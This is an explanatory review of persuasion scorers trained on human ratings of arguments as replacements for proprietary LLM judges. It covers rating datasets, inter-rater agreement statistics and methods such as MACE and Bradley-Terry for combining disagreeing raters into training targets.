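# Persuasion scorers trained on human ratings as a replacement for proprietary judges of arguments

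## What a persuasion scorer is and what it replaces

A persuasion scorer is a model that reads an argument and returns a number for how persuasive people would find it. Researchers train it on arguments that people have already rated, so it can score new ones without a new panel of raters. Much of the demand comes from work on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which write arguments far faster than anyone can test them on readers. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review, counts 30 automated methods for measuring how persuasive these models are. It gives the usual reason for automating, which is that studies with human participants are slow, costly and ethically limited in what they can test. A common alternative is to have another LLM grade the arguments, often a proprietary one that a company charges for by the call. A scorer trained on human ratings could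 replace that proprietary judge.

### One argument, three scores

Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) collected 30,497 arguments at IBM for *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*. Ten crowd workers read each argument with its topic and answered yes or no when asked whether they would recommend that a friend use it as is in a speech supporting the same side, whatever their own opinion. The researchers combined the ten answers into a score between 0 and 1, giving more weight to workers whose answers tended to match other people's. On the topic of banning payday loans, "the interest rates are too high and trap people in debt" scored 1, while "i think the same as you, they should ban" scored 0.09.

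An LLM can score the same sentence without being trained for the task. A general language model that researchers prompt, without further training, to grade or compare texts is called an LLM judge. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) used the simplest version, which asks the model to rate a text's persuasiveness from 1 to 10. It might give the payday loan argument a 7. The model is given no scored examples, so the number depends on its general training and the wording of the prompt. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) instead had the model compare two arguments and answer "A", "B" or "Tie". Some of its prompts included three example pairs with human verdicts, but the model is still an LLM judge because the examples don't change its weights (the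 learned numbers that make up the model).

The third route is a trained scorer, a model fitted to human judgements of arguments that then assigns a number to a new argument or pair of arguments. Gretz and colleagues built one by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018. They continued its training on their own data until it could predict the panel's number from an argument and its topic. Its output is also a number between 0 and 1, on the panel's scale. Zelch, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing the Argument Quality Prediction of Project Debater*, rebuilt this scorer and published its output for single sentences. For example, "Evidence show the DP is more expensive" (DP is the death penalty) gets 0.45 from IBM's original and 0.48 from the better of two rebuilt versions.

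The definition of a persuasion scorer depends partly on the source of its training labels. Several well-known fine-tuned judges, including JudgeLM and Prometheus, were trained on GPT-4's verdicts, according to *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024). They imitate a company's judge at lower cost, and they are likely to repeat GPT-4's mistakes about people.

A trained scorer becomes a reward model when someone uses it to choose among a language model's outputs or to train the model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used one to choose outputs. At each turn of a political conversation, the system generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one the reward model rated highest. That reward model was trained on recorded shifts in people's stated views, not on recommendations like the IBM panel's.

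### Four things that go by the name of persuasiveness

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as an intentional effort to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication. This definition covers both honest argument and manipulation. It doesn't specify what a persuasion score should measure, and in practice scores measure at least four different things.

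Argument quality is the broadest of these concepts, and persuasiveness is only one part of it. Ocampo and colleagues use the standard division into logical quality (whether the premises support the conclusion), rhetorical quality (whether the argument could persuade its audience) and dialectical quality (whether it helps to settle the disagreement). IBM asked raters whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument in a speech, which combines all aspects of quality in a single judgment, including how well the sentence is written. Gretz and colleagues give "we should subsidize student loans for reach excelent education", which scored 0.05, as an example of bad grammar and low clarity.

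A text is convincing, in the narrower sense, if its evidence and reasoning give the reader grounds to think its claim is true. Persuasive language is a style, and a text can have plenty of it while its reasoning is poor. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) make this distinction in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* and say that they measure the style. Their annotators saw two short texts, picked the one with more persuasive language, and said whether it had marginally, moderately or heavily more. The instructions told them to look for features such as loaded words, appeals to authority and exaggeration. Annotators were also to ignore spelling and grammar, which had counted against the student loan argument at IBM, and to set aside "whether the persuasion is successful on you". Every annotator could therefore rate a headline as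 having "heavily more" persuasive language without being persuaded by it. When Pauli and colleagues gave the model LLaMA3 the role of a tabloid journalist, its paraphrases scored much higher for persuasive language than those it wrote as a science journalist. This is unsurprising as a finding about style, and it doesn't show which version would change more minds.

Belief change is an effect on a reader, so measuring it takes a different kind of study. Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults how far they agreed with political statements before and after a conversation with an LLM, then compared the final answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model they compared, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale.

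A rougher record of belief change comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changed it. Labruna and colleagues gave five LLM judges pairs of replies to the same post, one marked and one not, and had them score each reply separately. The marked reply got the higher score in 54 to 57 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. Showing the judges the original post raised this to between 59 and 62 per cent. These results are weak, but the task is hard because each pair depends on one person's reaction, which can't be fully predicted from the text alone.

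A panel reports how persuasive people say a text is, whether or not it changed their own minds. This is best called rated persuasiveness. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that automated methods agree strongly with people when scoring arguments, but have mixed results when measuring changes in belief or behaviour.

### Why replace a proprietary judge

A proprietary judge is a judge or scorer with closed weights, so people can use it only through its owner's service. Researchers have five reasons to want an alternative.

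The most obvious drawback of proprietary judges is cost, which grows with every text scored. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives this as a reason for using a judge that runs locally. Closed weights also make results hard to reproduce, so Ocampo and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. A hosted judge can change without notice. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge rescored the same answers a day later and dropped 24 of 75 "endorse" labels, probably because the software that connected to it had updated itself. The owner can also withdraw the service, as IBM did with its argument scorer in May 2024. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, lost one of twelve essay judges mid-study when its provider cut off access. Such judges may also disagree with people. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026)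 found that LLM judges scored a bare assertion that matched their training above a well-made counter-argument. Anthropic's own model-based scores correlated poorly with human judgements, according to a 2024 passage quoted in *can we predict persuasiveness better than anthropic*.

Only the last of these is a reason to train on human ratings, because an open-weight LLM judge on a laboratory's own machines would address the other four. A new version of an open judge can score very differently, but a laboratory that holds the old weights can keep using them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared one open judge, Mistral-Small 3.1, with its successor on the same research proposals. The new version gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, and 59 per cent of the top-30-per-cent selection changed.

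Open judges also disagree with people, so this problem is harder to avoid. The best of the twelve that Ocampo and colleagues tested reached only moderate agreement with human choices. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that a judge's consistency does not by itself show alignment with people. The case for a trained scorer over a free LLM judge therefore depends on the human judgements it was trained on, and on what those people were judging.

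### How researchers measure agreement

Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman correlation (ρ) is the same calculation applied to ranks, so only the order counts. Suppose people rate four arguments 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a scorer gives them 1, 2, 3 and 10. Spearman is 1 because the order matches, but Pearson is 0.89 because the scores don't follow a straight line exactly. If the scorer instead gives 1, 2, 4 and 3, both are 0.8.

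Neither measure shows whether every score is too high or too low. One of the scorers that Zelch and colleagues rebuilt correlates with IBM's original at 0.82, yet it scores all but one of 1,133 sentences lower, by 0.34 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Sunkavalli found a similar problem with twelve LLM judges of student essays. All of them correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Such differences may not matter for ranking arguments, but they matter a great deal for a rule such as "publish anything above 0.7".

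Cohen's kappa (κ) is for two raters who sort items into categories. It discounts the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates picked the more persuasive of two legal arguments 180 times and agreed on 100, or 56 per cent. If each picked either side about half the time, they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is roughly 0.06 / 0.50, or about 0.1. IBM's crowd workers had an average kappa of 0.12 on whether an argument was good enough to recommend and 0.83 on whether it was for or against the topic. They evidently understood the arguments but disagreed about their quality.

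Krippendorff's alpha (α) extends the idea to any number of raters, handles missing answers, and on an ordered scale can count small disagreements less than large ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people comparing the persuasiveness of two arguments disagreed 44 per cent of the time. Chance would give about 50 per cent, so alpha should be near 1 − 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.12, and the reported value is 0.118. Pauli and colleagues got a higher alpha, 0.61, but an LLM had rewritten one text in each of their pairs to sound more or less persuasive than the other, and deliberate differences are easier to see.

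Pauli and colleagues tested their scorer on 2,697 pairs of texts using ten-fold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test. The scorer's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.845 with the annotators' average, compared with 0.388 for a baseline that used only the lengths of the two texts. The same pool of 18 annotators judged both the training and test pairs, so 0.845 measures how well the scorer predicts those annotators on new texts, and is weaker evidence of how well it would predict anyone else.

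### From ratings to use

Every trained scorer involves five steps: collecting ratings, choosing a training target, training a model, testing it and using it. For Pauli and colleagues' scorer, three annotators rated each pair of texts. The training target is the average of their three ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3. An average near zero can mean that the two texts hardly differ, or that the annotators gave opposing answers that cancelled out. The model is DeBERTa-v3-Large, a later relative of BERT, and the test is the cross-validation just described.

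Pauli and colleagues used the scorer on five language models' rewrites of 200 new texts to see which model could strengthen or tone down persuasive language the most. In 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues ran the same scorer, unchanged, as one of nine published methods for evaluating LLM persuasiveness. They applied it to rewrites by fifteen models, nearly all of them new to it. The annotators had judged style, but in the 2026 comparison the scorer trained on their average ratings helps rank language models by how persuasive they are.

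## Collecting human judgements of arguments

A trained scorer learns to predict people's answers to one question, so the wording of that question limits what the score can mean. Researchers have asked raters whether they would recommend an argument to a friend, which of two arguments is more convincing, and which of two texts uses more persuasive language. Others have used votes from debate websites instead of asking raters a question.

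### One argument at a time

A pointwise rating is a judgement of one argument on its own. For IBM's collection of 30,497 arguments, Gretz and colleagues paid 280 people to write arguments of 35 to 210 characters for and against 71 topics, such as abolishing capital punishment. Writers knew they would earn extra if raters thought a speaker could use their argument "as is". Ten raters per argument then answered yes or no to much the same question. The researchers chose yes or no over a ten-point scale to avoid disagreement caused by people using the scale differently, since one person's 7 may be another's 5.

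Raters also marked whether each argument supported or opposed its topic. This question has a right answer, so it can serve as an attention check. The researchers placed hidden test questions about stance before a fifth of the arguments and removed anyone who failed more than 20 per cent of these questions. This usually excluded 5 to 10 per cent of raters. Only 600 people could take part, all of whom had agreed well with other raters in the team's past tasks.

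Even with these checks, the raters agreed far less on quality (a kappa of 0.12) than on stance (0.83). If two raters each said yes to 70 per cent of arguments on quality, they would agree 58 per cent of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.12 would mean they agreed about 63 per cent of the time. On stance, chance agreement is about 50 per cent, so a kappa of 0.83 means they agreed about 92 per cent of the time.

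The gap points to real disagreement rather than carelessness, but the comparison is slightly unfair to the quality ratings because the researchers had removed people who failed on stance and had no answer key for removing anyone on quality. Kappa also can't show whether raters hold different but steady standards or rate middling arguments almost at random. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help to separate the two.

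An average of several people's answers is more stable than a single answer. Gretz and colleagues randomly split each argument's ten answers into two groups of five and scored each group separately. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.42, so the averages contain real signal, but a different five people would have ranked the arguments quite differently.

### Two arguments at a time

In a pairwise judgement, the rater chooses the better of two arguments. In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) used this format because they thought a score for a single argument would depend too much on the reader's beliefs and prejudices. They took arguments of 10 to 110 words from two debate websites, covering 16 two-sided debates. They paired each argument only with others on the same side, so that a rater's own opinion would favour neither. This gave 16,927 pairs.

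Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged each pair of arguments. They had to choose the more convincing argument or call the two equal, and give a reason in 30 to 140 characters. The instructions told them to be objective and not to judge whether a claim was true. The researchers read the reasons to check quality and rejected 1,161 of about 85,000 assignments, from workers who pasted the same reason repeatedly, copied the arguments, argued back or wrote nonsense.

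Habernal and Gurevych report no kappa or alpha, on the grounds that other researchers had recently disputed whether these measures suit crowdsourced data. They instead report an accuracy of 0.935 from a pilot study. For each pair, they compared the choice of the most reliable worker who judged it with a final label that the same choice had helped to set. Agreement between two ordinary workers was very likely lower.

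About a fifth of the final labels were ties. If A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C, and the researchers checked how often the judgements broke this rule. Contradictions appeared much sooner when they kept the ties, so people seem to judge "better" more consistently than "equal". The cleaned version has no ties or contradictions and contains 11,650 pairs, about 69 per cent of those the workers judged. It is still in use, for example in *Persuasion Index* (2026), but it leaves out many of the cases that people found hard.

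*Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019), from an earlier IBM project, collected both pointwise and pairwise judgements of the same arguments. The 6,257 arguments came from members of a debating club and people who attended its events, and 15 to 17 raters judged each item. For single arguments, raters answered the question about recommending an argument to a friend. For 14,000 pairs, they said which argument "would have been preferred by most people". Mean kappa was 0.10 for single arguments and 0.42 for pairs. Pairwise judgements were also more reproducible. Scores from two halves of the raters correlated at 0.53 for single arguments, while a second round of pairwise judgements a few months later correlated with the first at 0.81.

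Several things besides the format favoured the pairs. The researchers compared only arguments whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2, which made a clear winner more likely. Their test questions for pairs were about quality and so filtered out raters who often disagreed with the majority, whereas the tests for single arguments covered only stance. The 500 pairs in the second round came from those on which at least 70 per cent of raters had already agreed. Pairs may well be easier to judge, but these figures don't show by how much.

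The two methods mostly produce the same winners. The argument with the higher individual score won 75 per cent of direct comparisons, and 84.3 per cent when the scores were more than 0.5 apart.

Other pairwise studies have found agreement as low as IBM's on single arguments. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, agreement was barely above chance even though all the raters had passed both attention checks. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) had crowd workers compare 22 debaters and reports an alpha of 0.188, yet its overall ranking was stable. Conflicts between single judgements can average out over many judgements of the same debater. Similarly, the two law graduates in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* had low agreement on individual pairs, but both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall.

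Pairwise questions also differ in whose reaction the rater judges. Toledo and colleagues asked raters to predict how most people would respond, and the law graduates had to predict which argument was more likely to persuade a judge. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) instead asked which text "you find more convincing", with a third option for equally convincing texts. This is closer to the rater's own experience, but it still measures rated persuasiveness rather than belief change.

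### Pairs with a degree

Pauli and colleagues asked raters which of two texts used more persuasive language, and by how much. "Marginally" more meant a slight leaning, and "heavily" more meant that the rater could "clearly point to why". With three degrees for each text, the scale has six points. It has no neutral midpoint because the researchers wanted even unsure raters to show a leaning. The trouble with ties in the 2016 data supports that choice, but a rater who sees no difference has to report one anyway.

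The 2,697 pairs began as short passages from news, clickbait, Change My View, appeals for charity donations and US presidential debates. The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. Raters had to be native English speakers with a degree in the arts or humanities and a good record on the site. They worked in batches of 90 pairs after four practice examples with feedback. Each batch also contained two attention checks, which told the rater to select a particular answer, and five pairs on which people had agreed strongly in a pilot study.

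A batch counted only if the rater made at most one mistake on these seven items and had a kappa above 0.20 with each of the other people who judged it. Otherwise another rater redid the batch, which happened for 15.9 per cent of the annotations.

These rules help to explain the alpha of 0.61. The kappa rule excluded people for disagreeing, so some of the agreement comes from how raters were selected. The researchers also kept a list of high-performing raters and eventually sent all remaining batches to them. One person completed 24 of the roughly 30 batches, each with 90 pairs, so that person's taste is part of the label for about four pairs in five.

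Agreement also varied with the kind of text, and was highest for clickbait and donation appeals. The Change My View passages are the closest in the dataset to ordinary arguments. When an LLM was used to make one of these more persuasive, the majority of raters preferred the LLM's version no more often than chance. The overall alpha may therefore overstate how well people would agree on arguments alone.

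### What the judgements cost

Single judgements are cheap. Habernal and Gurevych spent $5,520, or about 6.5 cents per judgement, including the written reason. Pauli and colleagues' raters took 36.6 minutes over a batch and earned £20.10 an hour on average, which works out to about 14 pence a pair.

The bigger difference is the number of judgements each method needs. Ten times as many arguments need ten times as many pointwise ratings. Comparing every pair of n arguments takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 30 arguments need 435 and 300 need 44,850, about a hundred times as many.

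IBM's 30,497 arguments, for example, fall into 142 groups by topic and side. Each group has about 215 arguments, which makes roughly 3.3 million within-group pairs in total. Five judgements of every pair at 6.5 cents per judgement would cost about $1 million, while ten pointwise ratings of every argument at the same price would cost about $20,000.

Annotators don't have to compare every pair, though. If each argument is compared with only ten others, the work again grows in proportion to the number of arguments. Webis-ArgQuality-20, the dataset that Ocampo and colleagues used, contains scores that a statistical model derived from a sample of comparisons. Toledo and colleagues suggest collecting cheap pointwise ratings for all arguments and pairwise judgements only for those whose scores are close. Another way to save is to ask fewer people about each pair. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in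 *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, point out that methods which settle each pair by consensus need several paid answers per pair.

### Votes that people have already cast

Websites offer far more judgements than a laboratory could pay for. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) used the forum Change My View because people there try to persuade each other without a researcher asking them to. Users award a "delta" to replies that change their view. Readers can also upvote or downvote replies, but they may do so for any reason.

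Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SAD*, trained a persuasion scorer on these votes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with what they call human judgements, which were also votes from the forum. The result therefore shows that the scorer can predict votes. Learning to recognise replies that get votes for reasons other than persuasiveness would also raise this correlation. The scorer's input includes the preceding conversation as well as the reply, so it may infer how deep in a thread the reply sits and how many people were likely to see it.

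There is good evidence that votes partly reflect factors other than the quality of the text. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a randomised experiment across Reddit, which hosts Change My View. Their program gave new posts and comments one upvote, one downvote or nothing, then recorded the scores four days later and subtracted its own vote. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11 per cent on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5 per cent. For comments, an upvote made no clear difference, but a downvote cut the final score by 37 per cent. Because the votes were assigned at random, these changes came from other users' reactions to the score and from where Reddit's ranking placed the item.

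Position matters too. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) tracked Reddit users, who were about four times as likely to interact with the top post on a page as with the tenth. Timing has a separate effect. In mental health forums on Reddit, *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found that comments from the first 30 minutes scored lower on all eight of its quality measures than those from the next 30, yet earlier comments tended to get more upvotes. Having longer to collect votes explained only part of this, since a simulation in which voters arrived evenly and chose at random produced a weaker skew than the real votes. None of these studies looked at Change My View specifically, but its replies compete for attention on the same site.

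On Kialo, a website, users build trees of claims for and against a thesis. Their votes are closer to ratings, since they label a claim's impact on five levels, from none to very high. They can see the chain of claims above it when they vote. Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie (2020) collected 241,884 votes on 47,219 claims across 741 topics in *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact*.

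Many of the claims had too few votes or too much disagreement among voters to use. More than half had fewer than three votes. Durmus and colleagues kept claims with at least five, merged the five impact levels into three, and required more than 60 per cent of voters to agree. That left 7,386 claims, about half of those with enough votes and 16 per cent of the original collection. The same claim could also get different labels in different places because its impact depended on the claim it was answering, whereas a scorer given only the claim has to score it the same each time.

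### What the ratings reward

Gretz and colleagues checked which aspects of quality their yes-or-no ratings reflected. They sorted the arguments into five equal groups by score and drew 100 across the groups. Three experts then graded each of these from 1 to 3 on ten aspects of quality, without knowing its group. The top and bottom groups differed most on relevance, meaning whether the argument helps to reach a conclusion on the issue, with a gap of 0.72 points. The next largest gap, 0.64 points, was on effectiveness, meaning whether the argument helps to persuade people of the author's position.

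This is some evidence that the ratings track persuasiveness, but the effectiveness grade is an expert's opinion of the text, and nobody measured whether the arguments changed readers' minds. The researchers had also dropped five of the fifteen standard aspects, including credibility and emotional appeal, because they expected them to matter little for these arguments. The check therefore couldn't show whether credibility or emotional appeal raises the ratings.

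In *What makes a convincing argument?*, Habernal and Gurevych labelled the strengths and flaws mentioned in 26,000 of the explanations that raters wrote for the 2016 study. Toledo and colleagues note that most of these explanations favour the argument that gives more information, which is usually the longer one. Choosing the longer argument picks the winner in 76 per cent of the cleaned 2016 pairs, but in only 55 per cent of the 2019 pairs, where the researchers had kept the two lengths within 20 per cent of each other. A scorer trained on the 2016 pairs could therefore do well by learning little more than length.

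Tone also affected the judgements. One worker marked down a call to kill all politicians as "immature" and preferred the other argument because its author had presented it more intellectually. Pauli and colleagues' raters probably judged confident wording to be more persuasive. In their data, words such as "truly", "must" and "shocking" were typical of the versions meant to be more persuasive, while "might", "possible" and "I think" were typical of the milder ones. Raters usually agreed with the LLM about which version was more persuasive.

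Facts and figures help an argument too, whether or not they are correct. One pair from 2016 was about making physical education compulsory in schools. The first argument included the claim that 112,000 people had died so far that year from lack of physical activity, and the second was a complaint about the children of rich parents. Four of the five workers chose the first, one of them because it "uses statistics". The workers had been instructed not to judge whether the figure was true.

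## Turning disagreeing raters into a training target

A scorer usually learns from one number per argument or pair, called the training target, so researchers have to combine the answers of raters who disagree. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same arguments differently.

### Plain and weighted averages

The simplest target for yes-or-no ratings is the share of raters who said yes, which Toledo and colleagues used in 2019. If one rater says yes and two say no, the score is 1/3.

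Gretz and colleagues wanted unreliable raters to count for less, so they used a weighted average:

score = (total reliability of the raters who said yes) / (total reliability of all raters who answered)

Suppose the rater who said yes has a reliability of 0.30 and the other two have 0.10 each. The score is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.60, so the same three answers now put the argument in the upper half of the scale.

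Reliability here is a rater's average kappa with other raters who judged at least 50 of the same arguments. A rater needs at least five such raters to get a value. Reliability therefore measures only agreement, since nobody checks the rater's answers against anything else.

### MACE

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, estimates the raters' reliability and the correct answers together. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed it to deal with crowd workers who click through tasks quickly to earn more. It rests on a simple account of where each answer comes from:

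1. Every item has one true label.
2. A rater makes an honest attempt at an item with probability θ, which differs from rater to rater, and otherwise "spams".
3. An honest attempt always produces the true label. A spammed answer follows the rater's own habit, such as always choosing yes, whatever the item.

The software searches for the values of θ and the habits that make the observed answers most probable. It then calculates the probability that each item's true label is yes, which Gretz and colleagues used as a quality score.

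This score tends to be much more extreme than an average. Suppose ten raters each make an honest attempt half the time and otherwise pick yes or no at random, so each gives the true label 75 per cent of the time. Each yes then multiplies the odds of yes by 3, and each no divides them by 3. With seven yes and three no answers, the odds are 3⁴, or 81 to 1, so the score is 0.99, while the plain average is 0.70.

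The scores for IBM's arguments differ in the same way. MACE's scores are mostly close to 0 or 1. The weighted averages become steadily rarer from 1 down to 0, because raters said yes more often than no.

Gretz and colleagues tested both methods against new pairwise judgements. For each method, they grouped pairs of arguments by the gap between their scores and sampled 150 pairs from each group. Seven raters chose the better argument in each pair, and the researchers dropped pairs on which fewer than 70 per cent agreed. The table gives the share of the remaining pairs in which the raters chose the higher-scoring argument.

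| Gap between the two scores | Weighted average | MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Over 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The weighted average looks better at large gaps, but it rarely produces them. Fewer than 1 per cent of pairs differ by more than 0.75 on the weighted average, compared with 19.5 per cent on MACE. A gap of 0.75 therefore means something different on each scale, so comparing the methods row by row is a little misleading.

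When MACE and the weighted average ranked two arguments differently, new raters sided with MACE 55 per cent of the time. The researchers still leaned towards the weighted average because it gives a gradual scale, whereas MACE is designed to infer a yes-or-no truth. They published both sets of scores.

### Reliability or conformity

Both methods give more weight to raters who agree with the others. This makes sense when a question has a right answer, since careful raters will tend to find it and so agree. Argument quality has no single right answer, so careful raters can disagree because their tastes differ. A careful rater who cares about evidence would get a low weight on a panel that mostly cares about style.

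Hovy and colleagues criticise using agreement to measure raters' reliability, even for questions with right answers. Removing the rater who agrees least always raises agreement among the rest, and there is no natural stopping point. They compared raters' average kappa with their true accuracy on three language tasks. The correlations were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13, the last on a task where almost everyone was right and one answer dominated. MACE's θ had a correlation with accuracy of at least 0.90 on all three.

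That is good evidence for MACE on tasks with a known truth, but it doesn't carry over to persuasiveness. If two groups of raters have different tastes, MACE still infers a single true label for each argument. Those labels will probably match the larger group's preferences, and many of the smaller group's ratings will probably be treated as spam.

Gretz and colleagues have some evidence that weighting helps. When the plain and weighted averages ranked two arguments differently, new raters agreed with the weighted average 59 per cent of the time. However, these raters came from the same pool, which the team had selected for agreement, and the team again dropped pairs that split the raters, so a method that only rewarded conformity could also pass this test.

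Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* that excluding raters for disagreeing with their peers treats diversity as error and makes the panel too uniform. Weighting is milder, since dissenters keep some influence, but it pushes the target in the same direction.

### Averaging judgements of pairs

For pairs judged by degree, Pauli and colleagues counted "marginally", "moderately" and "heavily" as 1, 2 and 3, with a plus sign if the rater chose the first text and a minus sign for the second, and took the mean of the n raters' numbers:

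score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose three raters compare two texts and answer +3, +1 and −1. One strongly prefers the first text, one leans slightly towards it, and one leans slightly towards the second. For another pair, all three lean slightly towards the first text and answer +1. The mean is 1.0 for both pairs, so a model trained on the mean gets the same target for each and can't learn that the raters disagreed more about the first pair.

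The scale has no zero, which also affects the mean. Raters who answer +1 and −1 both see hardly any difference, yet their answers are two points apart, as far as "marginally" is from "heavily" more for the same text.

### From wins and losses to scores

Raters who only pick a winner give no degrees to average. A Bradley-Terry model can turn their choices into a score for each argument. As Ocampo and colleagues set it out, each argument i has a positive strength γᵢ, and the probability that it beats argument j is

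P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

If A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, A should beat B 75 per cent of the time and B should beat C 67 per cent of the time. In practice, the researchers start with the results and look for the strengths that make them most probable. If A won three of its four comparisons with B, and B won two of three with C, the best fit is 6, 2 and 1. The model can then produce a full ranking from a sample of comparisons. For example, it predicts that A would beat C 86 per cent of the time, even though nobody compared them.

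Only the ratios between strengths matter, so 60, 20 and 10 would fit equally well. So when raters compare arguments only within a topic, as in Webis-ArgQuality-20, the comparisons don't show whether the best argument about one topic is better than the best about another. Anyone who trains a single scorer on all the topics has to assume some common scale.

Researchers also have to decide how to count ties. Ocampo and colleagues count a tie as two comparisons, with one win for each argument, so a tie has twice the weight of a clear result. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* gives each side half a win for a drawn debate, so a draw has the same weight as a clear result.

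Bradley-Terry scores can hide disagreement, as averages do. If A beats B in 60 per cent of judgements, their strengths are in a ratio of 3 to 2. That could mean everyone found the choice close, or that 60 per cent of people firmly preferred A and the rest firmly preferred B. Webis-ArgQuality-20 has 13,952 comparisons of 1,271 arguments but only one rater per pair, so even its raw data can't show which is the case.

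### A Bayesian version for sparse and noisy pairs

A basic Bradley-Terry model uses only the results of comparisons, so an argument compared once gets a score based on one person's answer. *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* describes a method that also uses the text. It treats convincingness as a function of an argument's features, such as its words and grammar, and starts by assuming that arguments with similar features have similar scores. Comparisons of similar arguments can then help score an argument that has few of its own, and the function can score arguments that nobody has compared.

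The probability that i beats j is Φ((fᵢ − fⱼ)/√2), where Φ converts a value on the normal curve into a probability. A gap of 1 between two scores gives a 76 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives 92 per cent. Because the lower-scored argument sometimes wins, the model can fit an occasional contradictory answer without changing its scores much. The model is Bayesian, so it also keeps a range of plausible scores for each argument, which stays wide when the answers are few or conflicting.

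The researchers tested this on the 2016 pairs from debate websites, training on a single raw answer per pair and testing against the cleaned labels. The Bayesian method picked the right winner 77 per cent of the time, compared with 70 and 73 per cent for two standard classifiers. With clean training labels, all three scored between 77 and 79 per cent, so the advantage came mainly from coping with noise. The Bayesian method also needed fewer labels when each model could choose which pairs to have labelled. It reached 70 per cent accuracy after 100 labels, and the others hadn't reached that after 400.

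Treating contradictions as noise is reasonable if raters make mistakes, but less so if their tastes differ. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, extended the approach to large numbers of individual raters, on the grounds that whether an argument convinces a reader depends on their viewpoint and prior knowledge.

### The case against a single target

Romberg and colleagues argue that an argument can have several valid ratings. They looked at 304 arguments that experts, students and crowd workers had all rated from 1 to 3, and tested how well a hypothetical scorer that perfectly predicted one group's average ratings would predict the other groups'. For overall quality, a scorer that matched the experts would miss the students' averages by 0.69 points and the crowd's by 0.43, on a scale that spans only two points. The experts' averages followed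 the same general trend as the crowd's but were almost unrelated to the students'.

Some of this gap may be noise, since there were only three experts and the study didn't separate mistakes from differences in taste. Even so, the gap suggests that a scorer can fit its own raters very well but predict other readers' judgments poorly.

One alternative is to predict each rater's answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for systems that do this, scores them on some tasks by the share of individual answers they get wrong. If three raters answer yes, no and no, a system that predicts the majority answer, no, for all three has an error rate of 1/3.

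Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, tried this on two argument quality tasks. They borrowed designs from recommender systems, which predict one person's tastes partly from other people's. Averaged over the raters, their best F1 scores were up to 43 per cent higher than those of a model trained on majority labels. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and false positives. Random mistakes can't be predicted, so at least some of the disagreement must have been consistent, though this could simply be because some raters were more generous than others. Each dataset also had only five raters, which makes each person's habits easier to learn than if there were hundreds.

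Predictions of individual raters' scores may also be least accurate for the dissenters they are meant to include. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of subjective ratings, covering topics such as hate speech and politeness, and found larger errors for raters who disagreed more with others. The number of ratings a person had given made no clear difference to the errors, so collecting more ratings from dissenters may not solve this.

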